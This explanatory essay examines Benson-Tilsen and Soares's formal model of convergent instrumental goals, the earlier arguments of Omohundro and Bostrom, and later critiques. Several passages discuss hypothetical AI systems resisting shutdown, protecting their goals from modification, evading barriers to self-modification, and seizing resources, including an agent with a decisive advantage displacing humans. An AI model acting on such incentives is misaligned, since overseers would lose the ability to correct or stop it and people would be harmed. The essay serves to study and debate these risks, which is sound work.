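# Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model of convergent instrumental goals

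## The informal arguments before 2015 and what the paper set out to do

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), a nine-page workshop paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, addresses a long-standing worry that a sufficiently capable AI system would find it useful to gather resources, protect itself and resist changes to its goal, whatever goal its designers gave it. Until then, philosophers and computer scientists had argued the point in prose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a small mathematical model of an agent acting on a universe and proved conditions under which the agent takes resources even from places it does not care about.

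Benson-Tilsen and Soares both had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. In its announcement, *New paper* (November 26, 2015), MIRI described Benson-Tilsen as a MIRI associate and UC Berkeley PhD candidate who had written the paper "with contributions from" Soares, then MIRI's executive director. The acknowledgments credit Benya Fallenstein with the core idea of the model. The paper then went to a workshop on AI, ethics and society at AAAI-16, the 2016 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in Phoenix, Arizona. The program in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) lists it in the poster session on the morning of February 13. The workshop was small, with seven contributed talks and six posters, according to Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016) in *Reports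 of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*.

### Goals, means and utility

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Most people want money for what it buys, though a few may want it for itself. A convergent instrumental goal helps with a wide range of final goals, as money does for people who want different things.

To reason about this precisely, economists use a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent is rarely sure what its actions will lead to, so it weighs each outcome's utility by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility:

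EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o), with the sum running over all outcomes o.

A utility maximizer takes whichever available action has the highest expected utility.

Maximizing expected utility can give an agent instrumental goals that nobody programmed into it. Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins, with no term for survival. It would win 1,000 more games if it kept running, but there is a 10 percent chance that its owner unplugs it before it plays any of them, so its expected utility is 900. A precaution that cuts the chance of unplugging to 1 percent raises its expected utility to 990, so the precaution is worth taking if the robot gives up fewer than 90 wins to take it.

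Much of the later literature relies on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument for expecting an AI system to resemble a utility maximizer. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) appealed to the expected utility theorem of economics. He said that an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, or else others can exploit it, so that it loses resources and gets nothing it values in return. His example was a traveler who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. In markets and natural selection, such irrationalities are a disadvantage only where some competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro argued that a system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to remove all of them in advance, as long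 as the repair didn't take too many resources.

That argument is about what self-modifying systems would eventually become, and it described no system that existed in 2008. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define their agent as a utility maximizer instead of repeating the argument.

### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in February 2008. He set out to show that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless system. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would model their own workings and improve themselves. They would express their goals as utility functions and act increasingly like the rational agents of economics. They would protect their utility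 functions from modification and themselves from harm, and they would acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro expected systems to improve themselves because a change to a system's own software or hardware affects everything it does afterwards, while most actions have a limited effect. If a system makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster in its domain, he said, it gets "better performance forever". Self-modification is also dangerous from the system's own standpoint, because a change that subtly altered its goals would last too. He therefore expected systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He thought it hopeless to forbid the changes, because a system with a good enough reason to modify itself would look for a way around any barrier protecting its code, perhaps by building a second system to do the computations it could not do itself.

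His reason for resource acquisition is simpler. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and an agent whose goal does not mention other people has no prior reason to care whom it hurts to get them. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expanded the example of the chess robot, which needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has an incentive to break into computers and rob banks. Resources gained early are worth more because the system can use them for longer and competitors then cannot have them.

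The arguments for self-improvement and for resource acquisition are separate, though easy to confuse. A chess robot could rewrite its search algorithm and play better on the hardware it already has. It could also take over a second computer and run the old algorithm on both. The physicist Max Tegmark kept a similar distinction when he restated the case in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), separating the incentive to acquire resources and use them better from the incentive to improve the system's learning algorithms and overall architecture.

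Omohundro connected resources to better thinking through what he called the resource balance principle. Under this principle, a system should divide its resources among its parts so that a small addition to any part would raise expected utility by the same amount. If extra computation would add more expected utility in planning than in memory, the system should shift some from memory to planning. More resources can therefore support better thinking, but how much of them the system should devote to it depends on the returns, which can't be determined just by arguing that resources are useful.

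### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the list of drives into a general claim. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) first defended the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He then offered the instrumental convergence thesis as one reason we can still predict something about what an unfamiliar intelligence would do. According to this thesis, many different final goals give an agent the same intermediate goals, of which he listed five.

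- Self-preservation: an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- Goal preservation, which he called "goal-content integrity": an agent is likelier to go on serving its present final goals if it still has them later. Bostrom thought this in a sense more fundamental than survival, especially for software that can make exact duplicates of itself.
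- Cognitive enhancement: improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve decisions, and so make success likelier. Agents will tend to value information for similar reasons. He attached a number of exceptions, such as an agent with reliable expert advice to hand.
- Better technology: more efficient ways of turning inputs into things the agent values. One of his examples is a software agent finding algorithms that run its mental functions faster on the same hardware, which could as easily have gone under cognitive enhancement.
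- Resources: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug that willpower might resist. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, yet nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's discussion of resources contains the case that Benson-Tilsen and Soares later made precise. He argued that a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small volume of space, such as its home planet, could still use outside resources to compute better ways of arranging that volume and to build stronger defenses around it. Even the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips sets no natural limit on the resources an agent could use. Once the agent has made them, it can keep recounting and retesting them, and gather resources for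 further tests, so long as no alternative has higher expected utility.

The thesis makes two claims. The first is that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, which Bostrom infers from the first, is that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His wording is stronger in the abstract of the same paper, where he writes that sufficiently intelligent agents "will pursue" similar intermediary goals.

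An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Speaking Mandarin would help in a very wide range of careers, but most people outside China never learn it because they have better uses for the years it takes. To pursue something useful, an agent has to recognize that it is useful, the benefit has to outweigh whatever else the agent could have done with the same effort, and nothing in the agent's final goals can count too heavily against it. Bostrom dealt with recognition by focusing on superintelligent agents, which would be good at spotting instrumental reasons. He dealt with the tradeoff between benefit and effort case by case, conceding that gathering resources may not be worth it for agents that have no easy way to do so or that face rivals of similar power. The informal argument lacks a general way to compare whole plans that include the useful thing with plans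 that do without it. A model of an agent choosing its best plan can supply that comparison.

### Objections

Some people found these arguments too obvious to need defending. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, then an unproved mathematical conjecture, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. Others thought the arguments absurd. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) wrote that people had stood up, red in the face, and screamed at some of his earlier lectures. He added that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic of the self-protecting chess robot.

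Benson-Tilsen and Soares collected the published objections. Two of them accept that instrumental goals converge but dispute which goals are on the list. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation, collaboration and trade are also useful for nearly every goal, so intelligent systems must become ethical. He called ethics "an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior", meaning a state toward which such behavior tends to settle. J. Storrs Hall had reached a similar view in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, arguing that powerful systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. By the principle of comparative advantage, both sides can gain even when one is better at everything, if each specializes in what it gives up least to produce.

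This objection is serious because Omohundro himself listed trade among the ways of getting resources from others. But he also listed theft and murder, and Waser and Hall, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares report their argument, don't show that trade always gains an agent the most. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that it does so only while the agent would gain less by force.

Three more objections came from responses that Edge.org published in January 2015 to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" *What to think about machines that think* (Bensinger, 2015) puts the number of essays at nearly 200. In his contribution to *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), the physicist Frank Tipler saw no reason for violence between humans and AIs. He argued that humans can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AIs would have the entire universe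 to expand into. They would leave the Earth permanently, much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundant resources elsewhere give AIs no reason to leave the Earth's alone. Bostrom's example of the agent with one small volume of space already suggests this, because that agent keeps collecting resources as long as doing so takes little effort.

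The psychologist Steven Pinker and the evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel made a broader complaint. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's summary, both denied that there is any reason to expect AI systems to work against human values and get around the safeguards people set. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted that a machine could reason but objected to the motives people imagine for it. He said that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, a line that the writer Michael Shermer (2017) later quoted with approval in his own case against AI doomsday scenarios. The objection works well against stories in which machines want to dominate, but it does not apply to Omohundro's chess robot, which resists being unplugged only because an unplugged robot wins no games. Bostrom himself began his paper by warning against reading human motives into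 machines.

F. A. B. Cortese objects that superintelligent systems would be "inherently unpredictable", so nothing can be said about what they will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who say many others share this objection, answer with an example from chess. Someone playing a far stronger program cannot predict its next move, or they would play as well as it does, but they can predict with great confidence that it will win. As a system becomes more capable, its particular steps become harder to predict, while some properties of the result become easier to predict.

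The reply refutes the claim that nothing can be said, but it gives less support to Omohundro's particular predictions. Winning is the chess program's goal, whereas amassing resources is supposed to be a means to some other goal. A closer comparison would be the prediction that a strong program will keep its pieces. That is usually right, because pieces are useful in almost every position, but a strong program will sacrifice its queen when the sacrifice wins. Whether an agent does what is generally useful depends on its best plan.

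### What the authors claimed for the model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to give a formal notion of convergent instrumental goals and to show that it captures relevant aspects of Omohundro's intuitions. They write that their theorems "are not mathematically difficult" and would seem trivial to readers who already found his arguments obvious. Elsewhere in the paper they sound more ambitious. In the abstract they describe models that "demonstrate Omohundro's thesis", and in the introduction they say that his and Bostrom's intuitions were correct, "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

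That qualification matters because no proof about a model can establish that real AI systems resemble it. But a proof can make people who dispute its conclusion say which assumption they reject. Tipler's confidence that AIs would leave the Earth alone becomes a claim about how valuable the planet's resources are and how many resources it takes to extract them, and Waser's faith in cooperation becomes a claim about how much agents gain from trade compared with force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems cover only one of the drives that prompted their work. They set out to show that, under very general assumptions, "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources".

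## The 2015–2016 model: an agent, regions, resources and three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the agent's situation as a planning problem. The universe consists of n regions, and time is divided into steps. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region and decides which of its resources to commit there. It has no body or location, and is limited only by its resources and how the regions respond to its actions.

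An invented example illustrates the notation. An agent owns an axe and wants a bridge across a river. Building the bridge takes one log. A second region contains a forest, and the agent doesn't care what happens to the forest.

### States, actions and resources

At any time, region i is in some state sᵢ, one of a finite set of possible states. The river is either bridged or unbridged, and the forest is either standing or felled. The agent chooses an action aᵢ in the region, and a transition function Tᵢ gives the state that follows:

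new sᵢ = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

The next state of a region depends on its present state and on what the agent does there, and on nothing else.

At step t the agent holds a pool of resources, Rᵗ. The pool is a set of distinct items, so a hundred units of fuel are a hundred separate members. The agent gives each region a share of the pool, Rᵢᵗ, and may keep some back. Shares cannot overlap, so an axe in the forest is not available at the river during the same step. The agent's available actions in a region, Aᵢ(Rᵢᵗ), depend on the share it puts there. One action, HALT, needs no resources, so it is always available. A strategy ends when the agent halts in every region at once.

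Each region then gives resources back. A second function, TRᵢ, determines which ones, given the share, the action and the region's state. The agent's pool at the next step is

Rᵗ⁺¹ = (Rᵗ − ⋃ᵢ Rᵢᵗ) ∪ ⋃ᵢ TRᵢ(Rᵢᵗ, aᵢᵗ, sᵢᵗ)

The part in the first pair of brackets is everything the agent kept back, which carries over unchanged. The rest is whatever the regions return, which can include new items as well as ones the agent put in. Any item a region does not return is lost. For example, felling the forest with the axe returns the axe and a log, while building the bridge uses up the log and returns nothing.

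A resource in this model can be a technique as well as a physical object. To represent technology, Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest actions that exchange some resources for others and are available only to an agent that has the right machine or technique. For example, a region allocated a smelter and some ore from the pool would return the smelter and some metal. Space travel works similarly. The agent's actions in a distant region have no effect until it has obtained and spent certain resources, which stand for whatever the journey requires. Those resources are then useful to any agent that values something in the distant region or could use the resources found there.

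### What the agent maximizes

The agent assigns a value Uᵢ to each possible state of region i. Its total utility is the sum over regions, counting only the state in which each region ends up after the last step, k:

U = Σ Uᵢ(sᵢᵏ), with the sum running over all regions i.

This formula does not include the pool. An agent that finishes with a thousand logs and no bridge has gained nothing, so any interest it takes in logs is instrumental. The formula also ignores when the bridge is built, so an early bridge is worth the same as a late one. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, restates the model with utility added up over all the time steps, which makes an early bridge worth more.

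A strategy is feasible if, at every step, the shares come out of the current pool, the shares permit the actions, and the states and resources follow the transition rules. The agent picks a feasible strategy with the highest utility:

A = argmax U(strategy), over all feasible strategies.

Because Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that all the sets are finite, a highest value always exists. Several strategies may tie for it, and the paper does not specify which one the agent follows. The model contains no probabilities. Each strategy leads to exactly one outcome, so the agent's expected utility is the utility of that outcome.

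### Indifference and cheap lunches

An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every state of the region. Anything the agent does there must then be for the sake of other regions. Whether it has a reason to act there depends on what it can gain from the region, and the paper classifies actions on that basis.

An action is null if it returns nothing new, that is, if TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊆ Rᵢ. Doing nothing is null, and so is burning fuel for no gain. Every other action is non-null. An action preserves resources if the agent gets back at least everything it put in, that is, if TRᵢ(Rᵢ, aᵢ, sᵢ) ⊇ Rᵢ. The two definitions are independent. For example, melting ten coins down to make one spoon is non-null, since the spoon is new, but it does not preserve resources.

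A cheap lunch is a course of action in a single region in which every step preserves resources and at least one step is non-null. Felling the forest is a cheap lunch for an agent with an axe. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no starting resources, such as picking up a fallen branch.

Even a cheap lunch can conflict with other plans, because the agent may need the same resources elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore call a cheap lunch compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy assigns to the lunch's region or to no region. If a strategy needs the axe at the river in step one, a lunch that needs it in the forest in the same step is incompatible with that strategy. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy.

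Benson-Tilsen and Soares say these definitions are meant to capture actions that "pay for themselves", such as making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later recover. But this example doesn't meet the formal definition, which requires every step to preserve resources, not just the plan as a whole. Suppose a panel takes five units of energy to build and then yields one unit per step. In the first step the agent puts in five units and gets back only a panel, so that step doesn't preserve resources, and the plan is not a cheap lunch however much energy the panel eventually collects. The definition therefore covers borrowing a tool and returning it, but not investment. One could repair the example by making each time step long enough to include both building the panel and recovering the energy.

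### Theorem 1: when taking resources does no harm

Suppose the agent has a feasible strategy b that takes only null actions in region i, and region i offers a cheap lunch compatible with b. Let c be the strategy that takes the lunch in region i and follows b everywhere else. By Lemma 1, c is feasible and, if the agent is indifferent to region i, has the same utility as b.

The proof compares the agent's pool under b, Rᵗ, with its pool under c, which the paper calls Qᵗ. The two pools start out identical. Suppose that at some step Qᵗ contains everything in Rᵗ. Outside region i, the agent takes the same actions with the same resources under both strategies, and gets the same resources back. Inside region i, the agent following b gets back at most what it put in, because its actions there are null, while the agent following c gets back at least what it put in, because the lunch preserves resources.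 So Qᵗ⁺¹ contains everything in Rᵗ⁺¹, and by induction the agent following c always has the resources that b requires. Every other region ends in the same state under both strategies, and the state of region i doesn't affect utility.

By Theorem 1, if an optimal strategy has a compatible cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, then some optimal strategy includes a non-null action in that region. The proof is short, because either the original strategy already has such an action or the agent can add the lunch without losing utility. Free lunches are compatible with every strategy, so a corollary extends the result to any agent indifferent to a region that contains one, whatever the agent values elsewhere.

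The theorem does not predict that the agent will take anything. Suppose the agent in the example starts with a log as well as an axe. It can build the bridge straight away or fell the forest first, and both plans are optimal. In Thorstad's paraphrase, agents "don't mind" eating cheap lunches in regions they are indifferent to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly say the result shows how difficult it may be to rule out that the agent acts in such a region. Doing so would require checking at least that no course of action there is a cheap lunch compatible with any optimal strategy.

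The tie is also easily broken. If the agent placed even a tiny positive value on a standing forest and had no use for a second log, it would leave the trees alone.

### Theorems 2 and 3: when every best plan takes resources

To get a prediction, the resources have to be useful for something. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region i. It still has its starting pool and whatever the other regions yield. Now suppose there is a plan b for the other regions that needs extra resources, and a cheap lunch in region i, such that

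- the lunch is compatible with b;
- the new resources from the lunch supply the extra ones that b needs, when b needs them;
- U(b) > u.

Theorem 2 says that if the agent is indifferent to region i, then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action there.

For the proof, let d be the strategy that combines the lunch with b. The conditions guarantee that d is feasible. Its utility is U(b) + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the constant value the agent gives region i. Compare d with any strategy e that takes only null actions in region i. Under e the agent gets nothing new from the region, so it could have carried out the rest of e without the region, and the rest of e is therefore worth at most u. Hence

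U(d) = U(b) + uᵢ > u + uᵢ ≥ U(e)

and e is not optimal. In the example, let the bridge be worth 10. An agent that starts with only an axe gets 0 if it stays out of the forest and 10 if it goes in, so every optimal strategy fells the forest. This is the difference from Theorem 1: a strategy that leaves the region alone no longer ties for best, so it doesn't matter how the agent breaks ties.

The gain has to come from using the new resources to act differently in other regions. Thorstad's restatement of Theorem 2 leaves this out. It is about whether adding the lunch to an otherwise unchanged strategy raises utility, which it never could, because the same actions in the other regions lead to the same states. In the original, b is a plan that the agent could not have carried out without the lunch.

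The proof uses much less than the theorem assumes. It needs d to be feasible and better than anything the agent can do with null actions in region i, but it doesn't need each step of the lunch to preserve resources. The conclusion therefore also covers the solar panels, which are not a cheap lunch. If an agent has the resources to build them and ends up with a better result elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes some non-null action in the region. The theorem amounts to the claim that if some plan that uses a region's resources is better than every plan that doesn't, the best plan uses them.

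Theorem 3 drops the assumption of indifference. Let Δuᵢ be the difference between the agent's values for the best and worst states of region i:

Δuᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|, over all pairs of states s and s′ of the region.

Keep the conditions of Theorem 2, but require a larger gain, U(b) > u + Δuᵢ. Then every optimal strategy still has a non-null action in region i. The proof gives d the worst possible luck and e the best. Even if d leaves the region in its worst state, and e leaves it in its best,

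U(d) ≥ U(b) + min Uᵢ > u + Δuᵢ + min Uᵢ = u + max Uᵢ ≥ U(e)

If the agent values a standing forest at 4 and a felled one at 0, it fells the forest to build a bridge worth 10. If it values the standing forest at 12, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent leaves the forest standing.

The condition in Theorem 3 is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because Δuᵢ includes states that the agent's plan would never bring about. Suppose a standing forest is worth 4 and a felled one 0, but a forest burned to ash is worth −100. Then Δuᵢ is 104, so the theorem does not apply to a bridge worth 10, even though the agent would still fell the trees to build it.

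Benson-Tilsen and Soares interpret Theorem 3 as "a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis". They say most agents will have a strong incentive to take actions that yield more resources than they use up, if those resources make other actions possible, unless the agents care enough about the region concerned. In its announcement, MIRI says that highly capable agents "nearly always" try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to be worth extracting. The theorems don't establish "most" or "nearly always". Whether U(b) exceeds u depends on the agent's utility function and on what the other regions offer, and the paper doesn't measure how many utility functions satisfy the condition. It seems plausible that a great many do when the resource is something like energy, but that is a judgment about energy and doesn't follow from the theorems.

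The theorems also don't determine how much the agent takes, since they guarantee only that it takes at least one non-null action. If the forest had a thousand trees and the bridge needed one log, Theorem 2 would guarantee that the agent takes something from the forest, but Theorem 1 would only permit it to fell the other 999 trees. The claim that agents tend to seize all available resources needs the further premise that more resources keep being useful, as they do in the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe.

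### The assumptions behind the proofs

Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarize their argument by saying that resources "can only lead to more freedom of action" and so "are never detrimental". That holds in the model because the formula for the next pool of resources carries over every unallocated item intact, with no storage, upkeep or decay. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general condition that adding options can't lower the best attainable value if the old options keep their values and stay available without requiring anything extra. It adds that, in practice, acquiring resources may take time, change the environment or provoke responses that make the resources worth less.

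Mark Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, makes a similar complaint about maintenance. More resources mean more things to monitor, and he imagines an agent planning to extract large amounts of gas from an empty hole because a sensor on one of its probes has failed. Theorem 1 would fail if resources needed upkeep, because it requires extra resources to be harmless. Upkeep weakens the reasoning behind Theorem 2 less, because an agent that still gains after upkeep has a reason to take the resources.

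The model also lets the agent act in every region at every step, so work in the forest never delays work at the river unless both need the same item. This assumption is false for an agent with only one team of engineers. The model can represent such an agent by treating the team as a resource that every action requires and then returns. Since shares can't overlap, the team can then be in only one region at a time. But that version has no free lunches, and a cheap lunch is compatible only with strategies that leave the team idle for long enough.

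Because only the final state counts, an agent also loses nothing by delay, even if it spends a thousand steps gathering materials for a bridge. Lateness matters only if it is part of a region's state. For example, the river's state could include the year, and a bridge built after the flood could have no value. An agent in a hurry might then pass up a cheap lunch even though none of its steps uses up resources.

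The proofs also rely on certainty. A given action in a given state always has the same result, and the agent chooses as if it knew that result, so it has nothing to find out. If felling a tree had a 1 percent chance of breaking the axe, it would no longer be a cheap lunch, because the agent could not count on getting the axe back. Felling the tree might well still be worthwhile, but showing this would take an expected-utility calculation that the theorems do not include.

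Finally, regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Smoke from a burning forest can't reach the river. If people lived in the forest, its transition rules could have them break an axe that the agent brought in. But they could not go to the river and pull down the bridge, or touch anything the agent had kept back in its pool. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that independent regions are "not entirely realistic", since physics has no such built-in boundaries. They adopt the assumption so that they can describe an agent that has a use for a part of the universe without caring about it. The assumption also excludes a common reason for not taking other people's things, which is that the owners may pursue whoever took them.

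## What the authors concluded about resources and people, and the criticism since

The theorems show that an agent takes some resources from a region when doing so helps it achieve its goals. To reach conclusions about people, Benson-Tilsen and Soares apply the model to a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which extra energy is nearly always useful.

### The Bit Universe

Each region in the Bit Universe is a row of m bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for a disordered bit that the agent can no longer use. At each step the agent may burn one bit in each region, which turns a 0 or a 1 into an X for good and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend one unit of energy in a region to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent gives each region i a weight wᵢ of zero or more, and it wants as many 1s as possible at the end, counted by weight:

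U = Σ wᵢ × (number of 1s in region i)

Burning a bit is a free lunch, because it takes no energy and yields some.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider an agent that is indifferent to one region, h, and gives every other region a positive weight. They show that if the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in h. Suppose a strategy leaves two bits of h unburned. If a 0 remains in some other region, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to flip that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h, because h supplied too little energy to flip every 0. It could have spared that bit and burned one of the two from h instead, then burned the other if the spared bit still needed flipping. In both cases the agent would gain utility, so the original strategy wasn't optimal.

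The argument assumes that the agent starts with no energy and that the other regions contain many zeros. If those regions contained only one 0 in total, the agent would need one unit of energy and have no use for the rest of h.

If the agent cares about h, no optimal strategy leaves two 0s there, because burning one to flip the other would raise utility. The rest of the outcome depends on both the starting bits and the weights. An agent that needs energy may burn a 0 in a region it values more rather than a 1 in a region it values less, because the 0 adds no utility.

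An invented case shows how the agent's behavior changes with the weight. Region a starts as 0000 and has weight 1. Region h, where people live, starts as 0110 and has weight w. The agent starts with no energy.

| Weight w | Region a at the end | Region h at the end | Agent's score | Best score if it leaves h alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 | 2.8 |
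| 0.6 | X111 | X11X | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | XXX1 | 1111 | 9 | 6 |

At w = 0.4, the agent burns all of h and scores 4. If it kept the two 1s in h and burned only the 0s, it would also have to burn a bit in a, and would score 3.8. When w is between 0.5 and 1, it burns the two 0s in h and keeps the 1s. When w is above 1, it burns nothing in h. It burns three of the four bits in a and spends most of the energy filling h with 1s.

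Theorem 3 covers only part of this range. Energy from h raises the best result in region a from 2 to 4, a gain of 2, while the agent's values for the possible states of h run from 0 to 4w. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent takes something from h only if 2 > 4w, or w < 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1 the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still burns bits there. (The agent also stops burning the 1s at 0.5, but that is a coincidence of the numbers.)

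### What Benson-Tilsen and Soares concluded

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that whatever the agent's values are, "it does not leave region h alone". This is true for every row in the table, since none ends with h at 0110, but not for every starting point. If h began as 1111 and had a weight of 2, the agent would have nothing to improve there and no reason to burn any of it. The Bit Universe also allows only one kind of preference, for more 1s. In the general model, an agent could value 0110 far above any other state of h, and it would then keep h as it was.

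They add that such an agent is unlikely to satisfy the people in h, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and because the agent pushes the universe to an extreme. This conclusion depends heavily on the claim of independence, which no theorem in the paper supports. For that claim they cite Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a cofounder of MIRI. A region of four bits has 81 possible states, so if people's favorite state had no connection to the agent's, the two would coincide about one time in 81. In a region of a hundred bits, they would almost never coincide. This calculation wouldn't apply if the designers had managed to connect the agent's preferences to people's.

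Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that cooperating with people through trade may be the easiest way for an agent to get resources from the human region. They call this a reasonable assumption as long as the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But if an agent gained what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, it could get far more by covering the land with robotic laboratories that people could not stop, and it would do so with little regard for whether humans could still live there.

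That conclusion follows from the definition of the agent as a maximizer. The theorems add little to it, because the model has no second agent to bargain with. Each region responds to an action by a fixed rule, so the model can include people only if the agent can already predict what they will do. Waser and Hall's optimism depends on how powerful an agent would have to be before it gains more by taking than by trading, and the model gives no estimate of this.

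Benson-Tilsen and Soares's answer to Tipler depends on whether extracting the Earth's resources would yield more than it consumes. According to figures they cite from the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, a square meter of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass. Burning everything that grows on a plot would thus yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight. These figures cover only what extraction yields. For what it consumes, they rely on the observation that humans have readily extracted a surplus from the same biosphere. An agent with limited machinery might still go to the asteroids first, but this would only postpone its interest in the Earth, because only the final state counts in the model.

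Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid the danger. The first is to avoid building powerful autonomous agents that maximize a utility function, or anything close to it. They trace this idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", meaning accept any plan that is good enough. They doubt that this would be safe by itself, because one reliable way to get a good enough result is to build a second agent that pursues the goal without restraint. The second is to give the agent a goal that gives it an incentive to change the human region in ways people find desirable. Soares had argued elsewhere for combining the two. They call it untenable to build a powerful agent that is meant to have large effects on the world and maximizes a goal that leaves out part of what people value.

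They acknowledge that nobody yet knew how to do either reliably. They also concede that their agent is more or less omniscient, and that the model may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would find. Their closing section goes further and adds self-preservation to the incentives that powerful systems are likely to have, though none of the three theorems concerns it and nothing in the model as they set it up can destroy the agent.

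### The 2018 walkthrough

The paper attracted little discussion at first. Alex Turner, then a second-year PhD student in computer science, worked through its proofs in *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’* (2018), partly because he had found little written about them. He was surprised that anyone had formulated and proved the instrumental convergence hypothesis, though only within a reasonable toy model, and he became slightly more worried about existential risk from AI.

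A commenter objected to the word "proven" because the instrumental convergence hypothesis is not a mathematical fact and so nobody can prove it. The commenter wrote that a researcher can build a toy model in which something like instrumental convergence happens, but must then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. Turner agreed and said he would edit the post. The commenter still expected convergence to appear across a wide class of toy models and to matter in the real world.

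Turner later proved theorems about power-seeking. In his essay *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that reality determines which plans are available and what tradeoffs they involve, but not which plan an AI picks. Any prediction of dangerous behavior therefore has to assume something about how the AI chooses. In their model, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use transition and resource rules to determine which strategies are feasible, and separately assume that the agent chooses the one with the highest utility. Both of their remedies change that assumption, either by making the agent something other than a maximizer or by changing what it maximizes.

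### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad wrote the most detailed critique of the model, in the 2024 paper in which he restated it. He points out that arguments for existential risk need the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue some instrumental goal so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's thesis. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He raises five objections to using the model to support the stronger claim and calls them premise shifting, the wise fool problem, designer neutrality, threat durability and amorality.

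"Premise shifting" means arguing for a different claim from the one at issue. Thorstad says the Bit Universe supports a claim about tradeoffs, that a superintelligent agent will probably meet some option that drains the human region for the benefit of others, and will prefer to take it. He argues that this is alarming only if the agent drains enough to disempower humanity. Philosophers have long debated such tradeoffs between people, nations and generations, and have proposed many ways to block the worst of them. Thorstad is right that the model doesn't show how much the agent would drain, since the theorems guarantee only one non-null action. His contrast between goals and tradeoffs is less convincing, because a maximizer pursues an instrumental goal by choosing plans whose benefits outweigh their costs.

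The "wise fool" is an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent the reasons against doing so. The closely related charge of amorality is that the results concern agents with serious gaps in moral understanding or motivation, and leave open how more moral agents would behave. He says it is plausible, but not news, that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare.

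The agent in the Bit Universe is indeed very simple, but the general model can represent an agent with morals. The state of region h could include a record of whether the agent had ever taken anything without permission, and the agent could value a clean record more than anything it might gain elsewhere. Theorem 3 would then not apply. The model's theorems don't show that such an agent would take anything, so they don't answer Thorstad's main point.

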